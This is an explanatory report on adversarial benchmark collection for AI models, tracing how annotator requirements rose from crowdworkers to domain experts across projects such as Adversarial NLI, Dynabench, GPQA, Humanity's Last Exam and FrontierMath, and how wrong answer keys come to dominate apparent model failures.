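# Scarcity of expert annotators once AI models surpass them

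## What adversarial collection requires of the people who do it

Adversarial collection is a method of building tests and training data for AI models. People write questions, a current model tries to answer them, and the collectors keep the ones it gets wrong. Researchers began using the method in earnest around 2019, when ordinary tests had begun to saturate quickly, meaning that models scored so high that their scores no longer distinguished them. A test made of a model's own failures is hard for that model by design, and collectors can gather a new one when it becomes saturated.

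Adversarial collection needs people who can write a question that the model fails and who know the right answer. When models still failed on idioms and dates, almost any careful reader could do this. As models improve, there are fewer such questions and fewer people who can write them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematics tests moved from grade-school arithmetic through competition problems to research questions that take experts days. Each generation of tests needed more specialised authors and more checking, and saturated sooner than the last. Eventually, a developer may not be able to find anyone they can afford who can still do the work.

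An item is one question or task together with its answer key, the answer recorded as correct. Annotators write, answer or check items. Some are crowdworkers, who take small paid jobs on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and have no special training. Others are domain experts, who have professional or research training in the relevant field.

### The collection loop

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty rounds of adversarial data collection with crowdworkers. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence definitely follows from a given passage.

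1. The annotator sees a context. Here it was one of ten paragraphs from old books, among them an account of Michael Faraday's family. In other projects it is an image, or only a subject.
2. The annotator writes an item and its key. One crowdworker wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts" and recorded that this follows from the passage.
3. The model answers, and the annotator sees the answer at once. On the Faraday sentence the model was wrong. Each worker wrote ten sentences about the same passage, which gave them time to learn the model's habits, and earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the model and later survived checking.
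4. Reviewers check the key. Other crowdworkers labelled each sentence without seeing what its author had recorded. The researchers kept the sentence if three out of three agreed on the label or, failing that, four out of five.
5. The surviving items go into a test or a training set, and the loop restarts with a better model. The researchers retrained theirs on everything collected so far and put the new version in front of the workers, at a pace of 550 new sentences a day.

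About 37% of the 11,000 sentences were eliminated in step 4. The fooling rate, the share of sentences that people answered correctly and the model did not, fell as the model improved. It stayed roughly level against a model that the researchers left unchanged.

Projects differ in when annotators can stop and how their work is checked. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), where the context was an image, an annotator could stop after fooling the model once or after ten tries. *Models in the Loop* (2021) also removed the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. Wallace and colleagues had every sentence reviewed, whereas *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) sent reviewers only the items that the model had failed, which saves much reviewing when the model is usually right. The sequence of steps stayed much the same when academics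 replaced crowdworkers, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

In a talk at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University argued that a fixed benchmark built from the surviving items is close to useless for comparing future models. He said the items can misrepresent the task they are meant to test, and that they penalize any model that resembles the one used to collect them. His objection did not extend to using the items as training data.

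### Writing, knowing and judging

Adversarial collection needs people who can write an item that the model fails, know the right answer, and judge whether the model's answer is right. Marro and colleagues list these as the abilities people stand to lose as models improve. A person can lack any one of them while having the others, even on easy material.

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe trying to fool a question-answering model with 100 questions they wrote about short passages. All the annotators had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. One of their questions was which political associate of Abraham Lincoln knew that he was ill on the way to Gettysburg. The answer was in the passage, so they knew it and could have marked any reply. But the question didn't fool the model,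 because the model was good at questions with a name for an answer, even when the passage contained several other names. Of the 100 questions, 43 failed to fool the model, and an annotator working alone needed about 26 minutes for each success.

People who write adversarial questions must know the right answers, and they can get them wrong even on a question that a child could do. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. Someone has 86 candies and 28 cookies, the cookies are split equally among 14 bags, and the solver must say how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key gave 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. In an adversarial project, that would look like a success for the question's author unless a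 reviewer noticed the error.

In Romero Diaz and colleagues' study, the platform marked the model's wrong answers as correct on ten of the 100 items, because it compared answers by counting shared words and treated any overlap score above 40% as a match. One question asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The right answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model answered *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The annotators knew they had fooled the model, but the platform gave it credit.

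In natural language inference, a model's answer is one of two or three labels, so judging it means comparing two labels. Longer answers are harder to judge, and a person has to do it. Nie and colleagues thought their method would extend to other classification tasks but were less sure about tasks where the model generates text.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to judge AI proofs in research mathematics, even with nearly everything in place that should make judging easy. Mathematicians contributed ten problems with complete, unpublished proofs, each refereed by an outside expert. The contributors also tried the problems on several leading models beforehand, and none solved any of them. Four AI systems then produced 39 proofs. Thirty specialists graded them, two or three to a proof, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The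 referees repeatedly found that the AI proofs explained routine steps in detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. The contributor's own proof was of limited help in grading, because a correct proof can take a different route, as some of the AI proofs did.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, makes the point more generally. Checking an AI's answer takes little skill when a quick check exists, but otherwise verification "collapses back into full competence". If that is right, a shortage of experts limits both writing and reviewing in an open-ended project, because qualified reviewers are about as rare as qualified writers.

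### Yield, cost and wrong keys

Some arithmetic shows how these abilities interact as models improve. The figures are hypothetical, an illustration that comes from no published study.

Let e be the share of submitted items with a wrong key. Let a be the model's accuracy on the submitted items whose key is right. (Annotators submit items they hope the model will fail, so a is normally lower than the model's score on an ordinary test.) Suppose also that the model disagrees with every wrong key. A valid item is one that has a correct key and that the model fails. The yield, or share of submissions that are valid, is then

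yield = (1 − e)(1 − a)

The collectors do not observe this directly. They observe every disagreement between the model and the key, whichever of the two is at fault. Disagreements make up e + (1 − e)(1 − a) of all submissions, so the share of apparent failures that are really wrong keys is

wrong-key share = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If e is 5% and every submission earns a $100 payment, 500 out of 10,000 submissions have wrong keys, however good the model is. The number of genuine failures depends heavily on the model.

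| Model's accuracy on correctly keyed items | Genuine failures per 10,000 submissions | Cost per valid item | Wrong-key share | Wrong-key share if reviewers catch 80% of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | $211 | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 950 | $1,053 | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 95 | $10,526 | 84% | 51% |

The cost column is less worrying than the wrong-key share, which is harder to reduce with money. A rich developer can pay fifty times more for an item it badly wants. But as the model improves, genuine failures become rarer and wrong keys do not, so eventually most apparent failures are the annotators' mistakes. With e at 5%, this happens once the model's accuracy passes about 95%. Reviewers who catch 80% of wrong keys raise that threshold to about 99%. To keep the wrong-key share at 10% against a model that is 99% accurate, they would have to catch about 98%.

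The same arithmetic inflates the fooling rate if nobody checks the answer keys. Annotators would appear to fool the model that is 99% accurate with about 6% of their submissions, when the true figure is just under 1%.

The 5% guess for e is close to the share of faulty items that Vendrow and colleagues estimated for GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Most of those faults were contradictory or badly posed questions, which do the same damage as wrong answers. For reading-comprehension sets, the share went as high as 30%. Experts writing about their own subject do not clearly make fewer errors. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), about 6% of 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026 had an error serious enough that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 preprints from August and September 2026, the figure was 1.5%,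 or two papers. The comparison with test items is loose because a preprint is much longer. Still, the drop is a hint that authors can lower e by checking their drafts with an AI model first, as many mathematicians now do.

Real projects show the pattern too. In *Adversarial NLI*, the share of apparent model errors that reviewers did not confirm rose from about 38% in the first round to about 51% in the third, which used stronger models. Some of those items were probably just ambiguous. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded by automated tests, is a starker case. Three experts had vetted each task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers rechecked the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4%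 of them. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty after expert review. Nobody had selected these tasks to fool a model, but the faults were still concentrated among the failures because the models had solved most of the sound tasks.

The formulas omit the cost of review. If five reviewers check every apparent failure and each is paid $100 per check, review adds about $550 per valid item against the 50% model. It adds about $3,100 against the 99% model, where the reviewers go through more than six apparent failures to find one genuine one. Five reviewers is a realistic number, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later programming test, used five experienced engineers to review each of 286 suspect tasks. Even that did not settle which tasks were broken. The human reviews marked 249 as broken, while a parallel review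 by AI agents under a researcher's supervision marked 200.

Errors can also be correlated, although the formulas assume they are independent. A model may share the question writer's mistake and agree with a wrong key. The item then counts as a success for the model, so the share of wrong keys among failures is lower than in the table, but the bad key goes undetected. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model had missed, so they could not find such items, and they therefore call their error counts a lower bound. Reviewers may also share the writer's mistake, especially if they trained in the same small field. A fourth or fifth reviewer then adds less than if their errors were independent.

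The most generous assumption is probably that people stay equally reliable as the items get harder. An author trying to beat a 99% model is working near the limit of what they know, so e is unlikely to stay at 5%. At 15%, the wrong-key share before review would be about 95%. Reviewers face the same difficulty. As Marro and colleagues point out, a problem can look hard because it needs a new idea or because its author left something unspecified, and a reviewer may have to nearly solve it to tell which.

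We don't know what share of wrong keys reviewers catch on hard items, but it could be well below 80%. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the system's output and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. Rating a video is more subjective than checking a key, but if reviewers caught only 44% of wrong keys, the wrong-key share against the 99% model would be about 75%, even before counting the sound items that reviewers rejected by mistake.

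## Crowdworkers against language models, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, adversarial collection was still far from the point where wrong answer keys outnumber genuine model failures. Untrained crowdworkers could fool one of the best language models of the time with nearly one attempt in five. Within about two years, crowdworkers on another reading task succeeded with fewer than one attempt in fifty, and researchers had begun turning to linguists for help. The models in these studies are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest here.

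### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI because tests of language understanding were saturating too fast. Models had matched people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in less than a year.

The task was a three-way version of natural language inference, in which the model reads a short passage and a statement and labels the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each worker received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left as the crowd chanted its name. The worker, who needed a definitely correct statement, wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model labeled it "neither".

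After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and workers earned a bonus for every statement that the model mislabeled and that passed checking. Two other workers checked each apparent success, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed.

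In round 1 the opponent was BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, trained on two existing inference datasets. For round 2 the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger successor, and added the round 1 items to its training data. They also trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For round 3 they added the round 2 items to the training data. The passages in the first two rounds had all come from Wikipedia, and round 3 brought in new kinds, including news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides.

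| Round | Apparent fooling rate | Fooling rate after checking | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BERT) | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 (RoBERTa) | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 (stronger RoBERTa) | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The rate at which workers fooled the model more than halved between rounds 1 and 2. Part of that drop may come from the higher limit on tries, which let workers record more failures on a hard passage. The slight recovery in round 3 came from the new kinds of passages. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate kept falling, although the time per success stopped rising.

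Workers also had to change what they wrote. A linguist tagged 500 items from each round by the kind of reasoning they needed. Numbers and dates, an easy way to beat BERT, appeared in 38% of the round 1 items but only 10% of the round 3 items. Idioms, word meanings, wordplay and outside knowledge all became more common. The linguist thought 3 to 4% of the items had an ambiguous statement or a debatable label, even though other workers had confirmed them all.

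Facebook AI said in *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset to push the limits* (2020) that its approach "makes this task impossible to saturate". Nie and colleagues had similarly ended their paper by saying that if models caught up with the test, "we will always be able to collect a new round".

Early scores were consistent with this. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds as well as the older datasets, got 73.8% on the round 1 test set but only 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3, where guessing gets 33%. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, did barely better than guessing when given only a few examples. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 models trained only on ordinary inference data. Most did no better than chance on rounds 2 and 3, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model,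 clearly beat it.

But those scores come from three fixed test sets, which can saturate like any others. Facebook's claim was about the procedure, and it holds only while people can write a new round of examples that fool the model. The falling fooling rate in the table was an early sign that this would get harder.

### Dynabench

Facebook soon turned the loop into a public platform called Dynabench. It open-sourced the software in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook debuts Dynaboard and Dynascore to advance AI research* (2021). Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynabench* that anyone could try to fool a model in a web browser and see which words had most influenced its answer. The platform started with four tasks.

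| Task | What the model had to do | Rounds | Items | Fooling rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | Decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
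| Hate speech | Decide whether a text is hateful | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across tasks because the interfaces and models differed. The inference figure is also hard to reconcile with Adversarial NLI. Items from that paper made up nearly all of the 170,294 items and had a confirmed fooling rate of 9.5%. Perhaps the two papers counted attempts differently. The table does support the broader point that people could still fool models on all four tasks, including sentiment analysis, which some researchers considered solved.

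For hate speech, the organisers hired analysts instead of crowdworkers because the task was complex, and gave them training and feedback throughout. For sentiment analysis, they gave some crowdworkers a sentence from a real product or service review to edit, which produced more varied language than asking them to write from scratch.

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI item at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets. They argued that adversarial tests could still be cheaper overall if they lasted longer. They also expected the cost per item to keep rising as models improved.

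MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks, later took over Dynabench. By then the platform had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 items. MLCommons planned to use it to host DataPerf, a set of competitions on dataset quality, and later combined the two projects in one working group. Adversarial collection became one of several uses of the platform.

### Adversarial items as training data

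Adversarial items cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. They make a harder test even if nobody trains on them, which is useful in itself, but part of the reason for paying more was that models trained on them were expected to become more reliable in general. Two experiments tested this and got different results.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with 984 crowdworkers, of whom 741 wrote questions. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that a phrase in the text could answer. The researchers randomly assigned writers to try to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to a control group that wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, which took two or three minutes. Those trying to fool a model earned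 another $0.15 for each question that did so, which meant they could double their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

The researchers then trained some models on adversarial data and others on an equal amount of ordinary data. Training on adversarial questions helped with other adversarial questions. On a set that earlier workers had written to beat RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT got 21.9% exactly right, against 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions. On 12 test sets from other sources, models trained on ordinary data usually did better. BERT scored significantly higher with ordinary data on nine, and by more than ten percentage points on six. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the scores were 35.1% with ordinary data and 23.5% with adversarial data. The gap narrowed when the researchers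 mixed in the models' original training data.

The adversarial questions had a different mix of subjects, which may explain some of this. Writers learned that the models were good at questions about dates and names, and wrote fewer of them. Some wrote puzzles about the passage itself, which the instructions forbade, such as asking for a number one less than the largest number in it. Models also tended to learn more from a random sample of the adversarial group's questions than from the ones that had fooled BERT or ELECTRA. If that holds generally, a collector who keeps only the questions that fool a model discards some of the better training data.

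Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round of data collection was not enough, so they ran twenty rounds on ten passages. Some crowdworkers wrote examples to fool a model that was retrained between rounds, some tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and some wrote with no model present.

To compare the three methods fairly, three of the researchers wrote 680 test items about the ten passages and five other specialists wrote 320 more, all without a model in the loop. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled each item, and the researchers dropped the 21 items on which nine or fewer agreed with the item's author. On the rest, individual crowdworkers were right 93.2% of the time.

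For the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the best model. By round 20, the order had reversed. The model trained on data from the retrained opponent scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. Wallace and colleagues concluded that adversarial data was worth its price in the long run, even at about twice the cost per item.

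This result comes from a test on the same ten passages as the training data, which had about 700 items per passage. On two test sets with other passages, all three methods did about equally well, so the experiment does not really contradict Kaushik and colleagues, who were asking about unfamiliar material. It does suggest that adversarial training data helps only after many rounds. The supply of annotators therefore matters more, because the workers fooled the retrained model less and less often as the rounds went on.

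### Adversarial items as tests

Phang and colleagues asked whether researchers can fairly compare a model with others on a test written to defeat it. Adversarial writing is expensive, so for most of their experiments they instead took four existing datasets and used an algorithm to remove the items that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the adversary, and scored all 18 on each filtered set.

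Filtering with stronger adversary models left items that were harder for all models. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. But the ranking of the models changed a lot with the choice of adversary. Almost every model dropped several places when its own base model did the filtering, and none rose. People had also disagreed more about the labels of the surviving items, so some of the difficulty probably came from ambiguous or mislabelled items.

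Human-written items showed signs of the same bias. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, where workers had tried to beat RoBERTa, while most other models scored about at chance. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because they had only two human-written datasets. They advised researchers not to judge an adversarial test's difficulty by the score of the model it was written to beat.

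A collector can reduce the bias by having people write against several unrelated models at once, as Kiela and colleagues had proposed. This is harder for annotators, because they have to find weaknesses that the models share. The collector can instead have a new test written for each generation of models, but that takes more of the annotators' time.

### The first signs of shortage

For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote 36,000 reading-comprehension questions against three successively stronger models. Kiela and colleagues point out that as the models got stronger, each valid question took longer to write and other people answered the questions less accurately.

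Crowdworkers' success rate dropped most clearly in *Models in the Loop*, where they wrote questions about Wikipedia passages to fool an ELECTRA model trained on earlier adversarial questions and machine-generated ones. Only 1.86% of their questions fooled the model and passed review, compared with 8.8% against a RoBERTa model in an earlier study, though stricter reviewing explains some of the difference. Each confirmed success typically took 81 minutes. At the $15 an hour that Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay, one such question would cost about $20 in wages.

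The bonus for fooling the model had an effect, since workers who weren't trying to beat a model fooled it only 0.63% of the time. But paying people to fool the model no longer produced many successes.

That study mainly tested a writing assistant, a second model that suggested questions for the worker to accept, edit or ignore. The most successful versions had learned from earlier adversarial questions, listed first the suggestions that the opponent got most wrong, and also proposed an answer. They raised the fooling rate to about 9.5%, and one version cut the time per success to 668 seconds, or about 11 minutes. The researchers noted that the job had become more like checking than writing. The assistant now found many of the opponent's weak spots, but workers still had to recognise a sound question and know its answer.

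*The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)*, in July 2022, had teams of more skilled annotators compete to write 100 questions that would fool a fixed question-answering model on Dynabench. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin came first, with a fooling rate of 62% before the organisers' final checks.

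The Texas team first listed features of language and reasoning that might confuse a model and tested them in pilot experiments. They found that the model often chose an answer of the right type from a part of the passage that resembled the question. One passage described wide dust belts around stars, with radii over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts with much smaller radii and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius between 80 and 90 units and sharp boundaries. The model picked "narrow", apparently because of the matching words. The team spent five to ten minutes on each passage, sometimes with as many as ten people working together, and skipped passages that looked unpromising.

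Romero Diaz and colleagues, who entered the same competition, recorded spending nearly 30 person-hours on 45 successes. One person working alone took 26 minutes per success, while pairs took 46 minutes of combined time and groups of three took 74. The annotators often disagreed about what would fool the model, and debating it took time. Practice seems to have helped, since the success rate in solo sessions rose from zero in the first to 61% in the fourth. All four of their science questions fooled the model, but only eight of 23 sports questions did. They admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use for real applications.

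The competition's model seems to have been closely related to the one that crowdworkers had fooled only 1.86% of the time, since both came from the same 2021 research on synthetic adversarial questions. The rates are not directly comparable, because the competition teams could skip passages and spent far longer on each question, and their figures are from before final validation. Still, the difference is so large that the model must have had many weaknesses that crowdworkers rarely found when they spent about a minute on each question.

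### What people expected in 2022

Researchers seem to have expected people to keep finding model failures, though they disagreed about how much skill it would take. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on extending Dynabench to new tasks, still described the platform's tasks as ones that "avoid saturation by leveraging crowdworkers". Wallace and colleagues wrote that adversarial items were "only limited by human creativity". Their best model scored almost nine points below an ordinary crowdworker, which left room for many more rounds. The organisers of the 2022 workshop treated creativity as partly a matter of motivation and made incentives one of its three themes.

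Others thought ordinary annotators would soon need help or have to be replaced. Romero Diaz and colleagues recommended experts for technical passages and crowdworkers for general knowledge. In a talk at the workshop, Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland described giving experienced question writers software to help them write adversarial trivia. He said computers already beat the best human players on normal questions but struggled with the ones these writers produced. This was encouraging because it meant people could still write good adversarial questions after models had overtaken them at answering ordinary ones.

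The most specific account came from Kiela and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that fooling models was "not as easy as it used to be" and predicted that linguists who understood how models fail would become essential. They expected linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers at first, but thought the linguists' success rate would also fall quickly if Dynabench improved the models.

They meant expertise in language and in the weaknesses of models. Knowing the right answer was seldom the main difficulty, because the passage usually stated or implied it. The 2022 discussions gave little sign that tests would soon need physicists and chemists to supply the answers, as the science test GPQA did a year later.

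## Domain experts replace crowdworkers, 2023 to 2025

Most tests that followed the reading tasks of 2019 to 2022 gave the model no passage to read, so both the model and the question writer had to know the subject. Test makers turned to people with doctorates partly because models were nearing the top score on easier knowledge tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that the best models had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects that had once been hard for them.

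### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) came out in November 2023. According to MindStudio, a software company, it grew partly out of lead author David Rein's interest in scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge or train models on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Experiments on that problem need questions that a few people can answer and everyone else can't, even with a search engine.

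Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions, each with four answer choices. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

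Guessing gets 25%, so the outsiders did about as well as someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest, and the experts did about as well as someone who knows just over half. The experts' score is low for people working in their own field. The questions may have been very hard, or some of the answer keys may have been wrong, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

GPQA dealt with this by selecting a subset, GPQA Diamond, which has become the standard version for testing leading models. It keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong, and leaves out more than half of the expert-written questions.

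GPQA chose questions that outsiders got wrong, whereas adversarial collection chooses questions that a model gets wrong. This avoided the bias that GPQA co-author Sam Bowman had criticised in tests built from a model's failures, but nobody had made sure the questions were hard for a model.

GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, well below the 70% expert baseline given in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. In its account of that model's work in science and mathematics, OpenAI reports scores on Diamond, without tools, of 92.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

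With a score of 92.4%, the model's answers differ from the key on about 15 of the 198 questions. Someone has to decide whether the model or the key is wrong on each, and an expert who typically agrees with the key on 70% of the questions is not well qualified to judge. A panel of experts with plenty of time could do better, but that costs far more than the original check.

### Humanity's Last Exam

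The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, brought models back into the process of collecting questions and recruited on a much larger scale. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The first release, in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. In 2026 the two organisations and the exam's contributors described a refined set of 2,500 in a *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

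Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, and the rest covers more than a hundred subjects. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. About three quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the others are multiple-choice.

Contributors first tried each question on four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tried questions without an image on two more OpenAI models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding more answer choices. Kiela and colleagues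 had proposed writing questions against several unrelated models at once, and HLE did this with models from three companies.

| Stage | Questions | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged | More than 70,000 | 100% |
| Questions that stumped the models | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 9% |
| Public test, final version | 2,500 | 4% |

Some of the 6,000 candidates went into a private set, which the organisers keep to detect models trained on the public questions. Contributors probably also tried several versions of the same question, in which case the success rate per idea was higher than it appears from the table.

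Even so, experts were again producing questions that models failed. About 9% of attempts stumped all or nearly all of the models and passed expert review. In *Models in the Loop*, crowdworkers had fooled a single, much weaker model with 1.86% of their questions. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the experts could use everything they knew, while the crowdworkers had only a passage to work with.

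The prize pool was $500,000, or $200 per question in the final public set. Contributors got $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most accepted questions earned no money, but everyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper, which may be worth more than $500 to an academic. So the prize money understates what the questions would have cost if contributors had wanted payment for their time.

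Reviewers had to hold a graduate degree in their field. They chose submitted questions in their own area, scored them from 0 to 5 and wrote feedback to help authors improve them. Each question got one to three reviews in this first round. In the second round, organisers and a smaller group of reviewers, chosen for their thorough first-round reviews, picked the final set.

Under the instructions that Phan and colleagues reproduce, a question should have one objectively correct answer, not be findable on the web, and usually be at graduate level or above. Reviewers had to confirm that the model's answer was wrong, because the automatic comparison with the answer key sometimes failed, and consider whether the recorded answer made sense. They did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers estimated that a typical review would take three to five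 minutes.

The limit was probably set because there were so many questions to review. Reviewing all 13,000 once takes about 870 hours at four minutes each, but 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, at an hour each. But five minutes is rarely enough to check a graduate-level calculation, so for many questions only the author had worked through the answer.

Wrong answer keys matter more in a set that contains only questions that models appeared to get wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and the models disagreed with those keys, about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers would have had one. The organisers' later audits estimated a 15.4% expert disagreement rate for the public set.

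The first scores ranged from 3.3% for GPT-4o to 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1, which answered only the text questions because it cannot read images. Low scores were partly by design, since the organisers had rejected questions that the filter models could answer. Those models still scored above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next. But Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1, which were not filter models, did little better. On the text questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.4% and o1, a filter model, scored 8.9%. HLE therefore shows little sign of the bias that Phang and colleagues had found against the model used as a filter, perhaps because several models had to fail each question.

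Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The highest score in the *Nature* paper is 25.3%, for GPT-5, whose developer could have seen the public questions. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the leader among models without tools, at 46.9%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best current score is probably higher. If experts would reject about 15% of the answer keys, a model with perfect knowledge might score only about 85%.

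*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations. The company's main index uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond. Saturation is the obvious explanation for GPQA Diamond's legacy status, but doubts about the answer keys may have mattered as much for HLE.

### FrontierMath

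Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, recruited far fewer people for FrontierMath and gave them a harder job. More than 60 mathematicians took part, including professors, Fields Medal winners and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required problems to be new and unpublished. Each answer had to be in a form that a program could check against the problem writer's answer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, and a solver who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one problem.

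The automatic comparison removes the difficulty of judging a model's final answer. It can't detect an error in the author's answer key, because the program only checks whether the model's answer matches that key.

Other mathematicians therefore reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Suitable reviewers must have been hard to find. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the research-level problems and said that they were not really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. If Gowers has no idea how to solve such a problem, the people who can check its answer are mostly the close colleagues of the problem's author. Epoch AI ordered second reviews of a random sample and found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to that of other major datasets. This estimate turned out to be far too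 low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

OpenAI paid for 300 of the questions and owns them. It also had all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch AI held back for independent testing. This is relevant when OpenAI reports its own scores, even if nobody trained on the answers.

When FrontierMath launched, six leading models each solved less than 2% of its problems, although they could write and run Python code. Scores rose within months. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post from early 2025, reports 20% for OpenAI's o3-mini with eight tries per problem, and 32% when it could use Python. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 40.3% on the base set.

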